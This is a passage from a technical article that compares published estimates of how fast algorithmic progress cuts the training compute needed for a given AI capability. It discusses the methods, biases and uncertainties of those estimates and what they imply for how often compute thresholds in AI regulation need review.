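Most of the change comes from which interval the authors put in the abstract. The interval of 5 to 14 months assumes that their preferred equation is right. The interval of 2 to 22 months pools results from many equations, so it also covers uncertainty about which equation to use. The first version also had a pooled interval, of 1.5 to 17.6 months, but only in the body of the paper. The authors also updated their data between the versions, which Epoch AI gives as the reason for the wider interval. Parker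 Whitfill of MIT found a bug in their code, but it had little effect. The preferred equation now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, so its central g rose from 2.7 to 3.9. The later version is inconsistent about the wide interval's confidence level, which is 90% in the abstract and 95% in the main text.

Converting halving times in months to annual factors stretches the fast end of an interval. The exact lower limit of the pooled halving time is 1.7 months, which gives g = 133. Rounding it up to 2 months, as the abstract does, cuts g to 64. Neither number is believable as an average for the whole period. At 64-fold a year, efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 10^16 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. A model that took 10^23 FLOP to train with 2014 methods would then have taken about 6 million FLOP in 2023, enough to train a one-million-parameter model on a single token. Ho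 and colleagues also say they are sceptical of the fast end. They are even wary of extending their central rate over the same nine years, because it implies a 22,000-fold gain and they see no gain that large in their data.

The upper limit of 64 therefore mostly reflects how little the data can rule out. Progress may still have been much faster in a recent year than the 2012–2023 average, and one such year would barely change an average over a decade.

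### Benchmark scores instead of perplexity

Perplexity is a weak indicator of whether a model can write software or break into a network, and the 2024 paper excludes post-training by design. Two papers from late 2025 use measures closer to what regulators worry about.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. A single benchmark can't track a long trend, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The paper fits the curve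 to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using compute or release dates.

They brought those in afterwards, with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The slope k says how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they needed models that differ in compute and nothing else. They found three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, for a weighted average of 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model with a known training compute and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A rise of that size is worth as much as multiplying compute by

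g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of g depends heavily on the slope k. Using the slope from a single model family gives g = 5 for LLaMA, 4 for LLaMA 2 and 20 for LLaMA 3.1, and the intervals across all three range from 1 to 50. The authors distrust the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it. They did exclude distilled models, and including them gave g = 5.

They also estimated k from all the models at once, without using model families, and got g between 2.7 and 3.5. That method is biased towards slow progress because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave a g of 20, with an interval of 7 to 40.

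Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by the time horizon. This is a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their equation for the rate is

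ln g = (growth of the horizon) / (effect of compute on the horizon) − (growth of training compute),

with both growth rates in natural logarithms per year. It assumes that a gain in efficiency acts exactly like the same gain in compute. They estimated the effect of compute from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that 1% more compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Doubling every seven months is a growth rate of 1.19. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, its growth rate is 1.39, and ln g comes to 1.19/0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or g = 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues, who used compute estimates for the particular models METR had tested, arrived at 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Epoch AI rounds this to 3-fold, with an interval of 2 to 40.

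Both papers convert the total improvement in capability into the growth in compute that would have produced it, divide by the growth in actual compute, and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress, g. In the ECI data, the result depends heavily on the slope, k. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs grew about 5-fold a year. If k is 0.20, the capability gain was equivalent to a 16-fold annual increase in compute, and dividing by 5 gives a g of about 3. If k is 0.12, the gain was equivalent to a 98-fold increase, and g is about 20.

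| Estimate | Measure | g | Interval for g | Time until a fixed line is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 1.7 | – | 4.4 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 | 2.5 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, first version, preferred equation | Perplexity | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 | 2.3 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, later version, pooled equations | Perplexity | 3.0 | 1.4 to 133 | 2.1 years |
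| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 | 1.8 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | ECI | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, simple regression | ECI | 20 | 7 to 40 | 9 months |

Apart from the simple regression, the central estimates for language models lie between about 3 and 6. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the slope in both 2025 papers comes from a handful of open-weight models, and both papers use Llama 3.1. Their measures of capability are also closely related: the score of Ho, Denain and colleagues accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues warn that a slope from two model families may not hold for other models, and that they measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR normally would.

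### Telling compute and algorithms apart

A regression can separate the effect of compute from the effect of time only by comparing models from around the same time that used different amounts of compute. If every model released in a given year used the same amount, and that amount grew 5-fold each year, a regression could attribute all the improvement to either compute or time and fit the data equally well. Real models are not quite so regular, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their work. It is also the main reason to discount the figure of 20 from the ECI regression, as Ho, Denain and colleagues do.

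Comparing models from the same year also has a flaw, which Whitfill (2025) describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. In the 2024 equation, every developer has equally good algorithms in any given year, so Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory would all have had equally good ones in 2025. In reality some are ahead, and a developer decides how much to spend on a training run after seeing in small experiments how well its methods work. Compute is therefore related to the quality of the algorithms, but the regression has data only on compute.

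To show what follows, Whitfill reduces the scaling law to its data term and adds a quantity ε for how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for the year:

ln L = constant − β × (ln D + r t + ε).

Here r is the true yearly rate of progress. Suppose the developers with the best methods also use the most data, perhaps because good data engineering and good algorithms come from the same teams. Models with large D then have low loss partly because of the data and partly because of the better methods, but the regression attributes both effects to D, so its estimate of β is too high. That leaves less of the fall in loss over the years to attribute to time, so the estimate of r is too low. Now suppose instead that a developer with better methods uses less data, because it is already winning and has no reason to pay for a bigger run. Then the estimate of β is too low and the estimate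 of r is too high.

Rearranged, the formula for the size of the error is

estimated r + s = (r + s) / (1 + q/v),

where s is the yearly growth of ln D, v is the variance of ln D around its trend, and q is the covariance between ln D and ε. If datasets have nothing to do with quality, q is zero and the estimate is right. The error gets worse when models from the same year have similar amounts of data, since v is then small and a little selection goes a long way.

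Whitfill then simulated the effect, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true r of 0.45, half the published figure. The regression's estimate of r averaged 0.165 when the correlation between data and developer quality was +0.5, and 0.93 when it was −0.5. As annual factors, these estimates are 1.2 and 2.5, compared with a true g of 1.6. The higher estimate is almost exactly the rate for data that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, so progress half as fast as they reported, together with a moderate tendency of better developers to use less data, would have produced their result. The sizes of these errors depend on how much developers are assumed to differ in quality, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

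Nobody knows which way the correlation runs. To get a clue, Whitfill compares estimates of the exponent β. Experiments that vary the amount of data and hold the algorithms fixed, so that selection cannot interfere, give about 0.37, while the 2024 paper gives 0.04. Since r is a yearly rate divided by β, a β that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the ECI papers, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's essay.

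The factor of nine is probably much too large. If selection explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, the estimate of β would be nine times too small, and the formula above would give a true r of about 0.1 − 0.9s. That is negative when datasets grow by more than about 12% a year. They grew far faster than that between 2012 and 2023, so algorithms would have to have got worse for a decade.

So something else must account for much of the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed their low exponents to the range of their data. Most of their models used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP of training compute, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Leaving out E is another possible cause, since the experiments measure how fast the loss falls towards E, while a fit without E measures how fast it falls towards zero. Ho and colleagues discount this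 because the exponents barely changed when they included E. But E came out close to zero for their main benchmark in that fit, so it was a weak test. Leaving out E would also shrink β and the yearly rate by about the same proportion, so their ratio would change little.

The methods used in 2025 partly address the objection. They compare models within a family such as LLaMA 2, for which Meta chose several sizes in advance and trained them all by the same recipe, so the slope does not confuse the effect of compute with that of better algorithms. Whitfill's own estimate with METR data uses this approach. At 3.5-fold, it is slightly above the 2024 figure, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold exaggeration. However, these estimates depend on only a few model families. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, researchers could look for an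 event, perhaps an unexpected delay in chip deliveries, that changed how much compute developers had without affecting their algorithms.

### Scores and scale

An error in measuring performance can look like progress if it grows over time. With the 2024 paper's exponents, loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%. In one case, researchers got the same 10% by undoing quirks in how a benchmark's text had been split into words. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reply that such effects are mostly noise, and that testing practices are unlikely to have shifted by that much on average every year. That seems right for a steady trend, but a one-off change, such as the switch from whole words to pieces of words around 2018, could still have inflated the estimate.

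Developers may train their models for the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which leading developers publish their results with recent benchmarks on which they do not. Models scored 0.12 units of capability higher on the first kind, equivalent to between two and three months of progress at the recent pace, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such an advantage would affect g only if it kept growing.

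A more serious limitation for compute thresholds is the size of the models. About 80% of the models in the 2024 paper whose training compute is known used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The EU's threshold is a thousand times the top of that range, and the American thresholds are ten thousand times the top. Applying the rate at those thresholds assumes that g is the same at every scale. The 2024 data cannot show whether it is, because equations in which the exponents change over time fitted them almost as well as the preferred equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues make the same assumption because they lack data, and say that the compute needed for a given capability may be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Epoch AI points to small training experiments in which the saving grew with compute. If that continues at larger scales, a rate estimated from small models is too slow for the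 models that the laws now cover.

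## What do comparisons of equally capable models say, and how wide is the overall range?

The statistical models all need a formula relating compute to capability, and a poor formula gives a poor estimate of the rate. Comparing equally capable AI models requires far fewer assumptions. Researchers choose a capability level, list the models that reached it by release date, and keep each one that took less training compute than all the earlier ones. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. If the line falls by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, g is 10^1.2, or about 16.

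For just two models, which took C1 and C2 of training compute and came out m months apart, the calculation is

g = (C1 / C2)^(12/m).

The exponent, 12/m, can make g misleadingly large when m is small. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. According to Ho, Denain and colleagues, the two performed similarly and GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. With m = 1, g is 5^12, or 244 million. AI research did not progress at that pace in the summer of 2025. xAI had used more compute than OpenAI to reach similar performance. If the releases had been a year apart, the same saving would have given g = 5.

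Ho, Denain and colleagues checked their main estimate by comparing models of similar capability directly. They sorted models into ten overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide, and fitted a line in each. The estimated gains in compute efficiency ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300, while the one from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10. The width of the bands may explain some of this variation. At their estimated slope of 0.168, 0.3 units of capability corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute, so a model at the bottom of a band can look six times as efficient as one at the top even without any algorithmic progress. They call the method quite unreliable and have more confidence in their statistical estimate of 6 times a year.

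### Where the 60 comes from

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, thinks it was a mistake to trust the statistical estimate over direct comparison. The statistical estimate depends on the slope from 12 Llama models, whereas a direct comparison can use any model with a known score and known compute. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, uses direct comparison as its main analysis.

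The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections. The capability scores came from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. Scher drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index and included in each line all models that scored at or above that level. Eighty models from 2023 to 2025 reached 5, the lowest level, and fifteen reached 45.

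The lines for scores from 5 to 40 fall between 9-fold and 210-fold a year. The line for 45 falls 30,000-fold a year. It covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored above 45 and used an estimated tenth of the compute.

The 60 in the title is an average of the slopes, weighted by how much Scher trusted each line, and comes to 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold. The median line falls 16-fold a year. Most of the gap is due to the line for 45, without which the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Scher's own estimate, which also takes into account earlier studies that mostly found slower progress, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The 60 has nevertheless spread more widely, and it is probably the top of the 3-to-60 range that Barnett gives.

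The main question about this result is how much it depends on a few unusual models. An early version of the analysis gave 200-fold because it used wrong compute figures for two models. Scher later removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and the average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Using only the most reliable compute estimates gave an average of 47 and a median of 13. But adding all the models with uncertain estimates, including Grok 4, produced four lines that fell at least 100-million-fold a year. Scher gave those lines no weight in the average, but they raised the median to 70, because four bad lines distort a median much more than one out of twelve does.

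Scher also made a forecast that could disprove the estimate. In September 2025, the model that reached an index score of at least 65 with the least training compute was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the lowest figure would be about 1.9 × 10^23, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. One critic had called the method unreliable but made a similar prediction of 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. The deadline has now passed, and anyone can check both forecasts if comparable index scores exist.

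### The best model and the average model

A line through record-setting models tracks the compute that the most efficient developer needs at each date, which can fall much faster than the compute a typical developer needs. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured both in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

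Progress that all developers shared cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of this period. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so g was about 3.5. The least compute that any of ten major developers used to reach a score of 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold. That fall took at most 26 months, from January 2023 to the end of the data, so it was at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year.

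The 8,000-fold figure is somewhat suspect. From the same starting point, it implies a model trained with about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which one A100 at full speed performs in 14 hours. Such a short run seems unlikely to produce a score of 15% on its own, and the figure may omit the compute used to train a larger model that the small one learned from. That score is also far below anything that would worry a regulator.

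Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency among models from the same company. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. With so wide a spread, the record for the least compute used to reach a given capability can fall just because more models exist. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 100 models will typically be about four times as efficient as the best of 10, even if nobody's methods have improved.

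For catch-up progress, this is only partly an error. A regulator who fears that someone will build a dangerous model with little compute should care about the most efficient attempt, and more attempts make a very efficient one more likely. The error occurs when the record-setting model only looks efficient because its compute estimate is too low or because it does well on one exam. Taking the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to select such models.

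Scher's focus on catch-up is also why the estimate includes distilled models. Scher argues that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, and that outsiders often can't tell which models were distilled. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute for the final training run omits the compute used for the larger model. SB 53 counts only the compute for the model itself, so a rate that includes distillation is more useful for a threshold like California's. If a cap stopped anyone from training larger models to distill from, a rate without distillation would be a better guide, at least once developers had got all they could from existing large models.

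### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b because they took about the same training compute. OpenAI released them more than five years apart, so the comparison avoids the problem with short intervals. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6ND gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion of them on each token. The same compute was therefore enough to train it on about 15 trillion tokens.

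GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions on MMLU correctly, where guessing would get 25%. Calculating g from gpt-oss-20b's much higher score requires knowing how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to reach that score in 2020. Epoch AI estimates this from the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models at different amounts of compute, and gets a g of 2 to 5. Over 5.2 years, that is a total compute saving of between 40-fold and 4,000-fold.

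GPT-4 helps explain why the answer is so imprecise. It scores about as well on MMLU as gpt-oss-20b and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 67 times as much as GPT-3. If GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3 purely because of compute, then five years of better methods cut the compute needed for that score by a factor of 67, and g is 2.2. But OpenAI's methods had also improved by the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Comparing gpt-oss-20b directly with GPT-4 gives the same factor of 67 over only 2.4 years, so g is 5.8.

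These figures are lower than most of Scher's. One reason may be that MMLU mostly tests knowledge, while the Intelligence Index includes newer tests of using tools and carrying out tasks. Few developers trained models for such work in 2023, so the older models score poorly and the newer ones seem to have improved a lot. Training aimed at the benchmarks may also contribute, but Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, thinks it justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models do apply some of what they learn to other work.

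### Missing compute

Secrecy about training compute can bias a direct comparison in either direction. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If Epoch AI had a good compute estimate for o1, Scher's line for that level would probably start lower and fall more slowly. A company may also have matched an old model with very little compute without disclosing it, in which case the line should fall faster. At the low end, GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to score above 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, because weaker models that had already passed some of those levels lack a compute estimate or a score. The lines for the lower levels therefore start with more compute than those levels needed.

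Most of the compute figures also cover only pretraining. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute for the vast majority of these models, though not for Grok 4. Even when post-training takes little compute, it can change how capable a model is for a given training figure. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, beat it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much. That is equivalent to a 47-fold reduction in compute per year.

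However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that this run cost $38, about eleven times the older model's $3.40, although the newer model needed an eleventh of the training compute. Before post-training, the two models performed about equally well, so on those tests the newer one did achieve an elevenfold saving in pretraining compute. It took the lead after post-training, with the help of much longer answers.

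Scher doubts that running costs matter much for catastrophic risk, since an attacker can afford them. This argument is reasonable for a task such as writing one exploit, which costs tens of dollars at most, but less convincing for the hardest tasks, where the best models may have to run for days.

Only a few estimates of progress in post-training exist, and Epoch AI lists three. Davidson and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times. In 2025, Ho and Berg put the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10-fold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal estimate of 3-fold a year, without explaining it.

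Only Anthropic's figure is a rate. A technique that gives a 10-fold gain could have taken one year to develop or four, and nobody knows how often such techniques appear. If post-training improved 3-fold a year on top of a 3-fold improvement in pretraining, g would be 9. But multiplying Scher's figures or the ECI estimates by 3 would count some post-training gains twice, because benchmark scores already include them.

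### The price of running a model

The price of running AI models is easier to follow than training compute, because companies publish it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

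The fall in the price of an answer is not an estimate of g, because the price depends on the size of the model, the length of its answers, the cost of chips and the seller's profit margin. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Restricting the comparison to open models, which competing companies can sell, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices left about 3-fold a year for better algorithms.

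That is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement as a reason to pool the two. The two could easily differ, though. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is efficient, which uses extra training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. Alibaba's newer model did the reverse, using less training compute but costing more to run. In either case, an inspector watching for large training runs would learn little from the price of answers.

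Roodman and Bye also found that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down. Training compute has no profit margin, but the amount needed may also fall more slowly over time if the easiest efficiency gains come first. Scher's lines for scores of 15 and 20 cover 28 months and fall 11-fold and 9-fold a year, while those for 30, 35 and 40 cover less than nine months and fall 17-fold to 26-fold a year. With so few lines, this is only weak evidence of a slowdown. If the slowdown is real, a regulator shouldn't compound the rate from a capability's first months over several years.

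### How wide the range is

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed perplexity, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, statistical | Training compute for a fixed ECI score, without distilled models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
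| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct | Least training compute within an ECI band | 10 | 2 to 400 across bands |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Training compute for a fixed MMLU-Pro score, adjusted for developer | 3.5 | – |
| Mertens and colleagues, direct | Least training compute for a low MMLU-Pro score | At least 6 | At least 60 with small developers |
| Scher, median line | Least training compute for a fixed index score, with distilled models | 16 | 2 to 30,000 across lines |
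| Scher, overall judgement | Catch-up progress | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Gain in MMLU score at equal training compute | – | 2 to 5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost, adjusted for hardware and competition | 3 | – |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of running a model at a fixed score | 13 | 4.7 to 75, by age of capability |
| Anson Ho, overall judgement | All training compute, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

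Some of these numbers, including those based on prices, would differ even with perfect data because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, while Scher's includes part of it. Scher follows the most efficient model available, whether or not it learned from a larger model, while the shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' study is what an average developer gained. A g of 3.5 for the average developer and 16 for the most efficient models could therefore both be right.

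Each range is wide mostly because outsiders lack compute figures for many leading models, so a few of the remaining models can change the result substantially. More disclosure would narrow the ranges, but they would not converge on one number.

Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year is a judgement based on this evidence rather than a calculation, and Ho says it might change with "what I had for breakfast". It looks high when applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models are almost six years apart, so a g of 10 would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency between them, though their designs are not very different. Better data and innovations that save more compute at larger scale could explain some of the gain, but Ho isn't sure that they explain all of it.

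Policymakers may not see how uncertain the rate of algorithmic progress is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. That range is close to the narrow interval in the first version of the perplexity paper, which its authors later widened.

Ho and Scher both put the lower bound of their interval for g at 2. For a legislature planning its reviews, this lower bound matters more than the gap between their best guesses. Under either best guess, the legislature would need to review a threshold at least once a year, but if g is 2, a review every three years would keep the threshold from becoming ten times too high. For a cap that has to last several years, the top of the range matters as well. After three years, the compute needed for a forbidden capability would be eight times lower under Scher's best guess than under Ho's.

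## Do efficiency gains reach developers with little compute?

A single annual rate of algorithmic progress, such as Ho's best guess of 10-fold, doesn't account for differences between developers. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, a rate measured on the largest models leads to estimates that are too early for when a small developer could reach a dangerous capability. If new methods help small runs more, the estimates are too late. Surveys of existing models have too little data to show which is more common, so several research groups have trained small models to compare old and new methods at the same scale.

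### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 perplexity study implied. (Hans Gundlach also led the price study, *The Price of Progress*.) They ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, putting older parts back one at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

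Most of the parts mattered little. Going back to the older activation function, a simple formula inside each layer, raised the compute needed 1.17-fold. The original method of encoding word order raised it 1.44-fold. Replacing AdamW, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, with plain gradient descent raised it 1.87-fold, as did moving the step that keeps each layer's numbers in a stable range. Older schedules for the size of the adjustments raised it by less than 5%.

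The gains were also smaller in combination. For four of these parts, multiplying the separate gains gives a total of 3.43-fold, but putting all four old parts back at once reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold. This is probably because the old parts suited each other, so an old part does worse in a new model than in an old one. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7. Both figures are below 3.43, so multiplying the gains from a list of published innovations will exaggerate progress.

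They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design before 2017. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time. At this scale the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. For improvements they did not test, published estimates give gains of about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 60-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

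### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training larger models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The modern transformer's lead over the version with four old parts hardly changed with scale, and neither did AdamW's lead over gradient descent.

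A growing lead is what scaling laws predict when two architectures have different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a for the transformer and as C^−b for the LSTM, with a larger than b. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, the LSTM then needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(a/b − 1). The two measurements fix the exponent at ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) = 0.42, which gives

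gain(C) = 6.3 × (C / 10^15)^0.42.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3 | Measured |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26 | Measured |
| 10^18 | 110 | Power law |
| 10^21 | 2,000 | Power law |
| 10^23 | 14,000 | Power law |

By this formula, a developer with 10^23 FLOP gets seven times as large a saving from the transformer as one with 10^21. But the lower rows are very uncertain. The largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, which one A100 at full speed performs in less than an hour, so the last row is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP. Even the 26-fold figure appears to involve some extrapolation. At that ratio, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16, which is more than any of the LSTM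 runs used. Researchers also know much less about tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted their own curves to all the runs and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the frontier of 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer increases compute efficiency 725-fold. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from what they call Chinchilla rebalancing, a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 OpenAI advised spending most additional compute on more parameters. In 2022 DeepMind showed, with a model named Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow equally, at around 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and fewer than two training tokens per parameter. By the later rule, OpenAI should have spent the same compute on about 51 billion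 parameters and a trillion tokens. The mistake wasted a small share of compute in small models and a larger share as models grew, so correcting it helped the largest developers most.

The other innovations together account for a 2.6-fold gain, which brings the total to 6,930-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations make up 89% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues spread the total over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 and get g = 2.23. Over the nine years that the 22,000-fold figure covers, g would be 2.7. Over the eleven years, the other innovations alone give a gain of only 9% a year.

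### Progress without new ideas

These results suggest that an annual rate of efficiency improvement can reflect growth in compute as well as better methods. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the method. Its efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but stays the same relative to an ordinary transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of two.

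For a compute threshold, the relevant comparison is with the ordinary transformer. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's transformers, developers can't reach it with less just because an LSTM would have needed thousands of times more. The compute needed falls only when someone finds a better method than the current one. A historical rate that includes the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM therefore overstates catch-up progress.

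*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how large the overstatement could be. The curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only a 155-fold gain with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, so g is 1.9 instead of 3.3. Most of the 155-fold gain again comes from the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers.

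In one passage, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain at 10^18 FLOP was only 20-fold, and conclude that small developers have gained less from algorithms than from better hardware. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their curves, since the power law above gives a 110-fold gain at the same scale from the architecture alone. If the gain was 155-fold, small developers gained more from algorithms than from the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Gundlach and colleagues use for comparison, though they gained far less from algorithms than the largest developers did.

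Mixture-of-experts models may make progress more scale-dependent than these figures suggest. Forethought cites two other studies in which the advantage of such models grows with compute, though the estimates of its size differ. One study estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at only 10^20 FLOP.

### Gains that appear in small runs

Experiments from September 2026 found substantial gains at small scale, mostly from a source that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Two researchers chose one openly published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText holds pages that Reddit users had linked to, while UltraFineWeb uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a scrape of the whole web. The researchers trained combinations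 of recipe and dataset at five levels of compute between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Because loss on different datasets isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data gives a combined gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, this is less than the product of the separate gains, which would be 44-fold. Small developers can get the combined gain because they can download both the recipes and the data.

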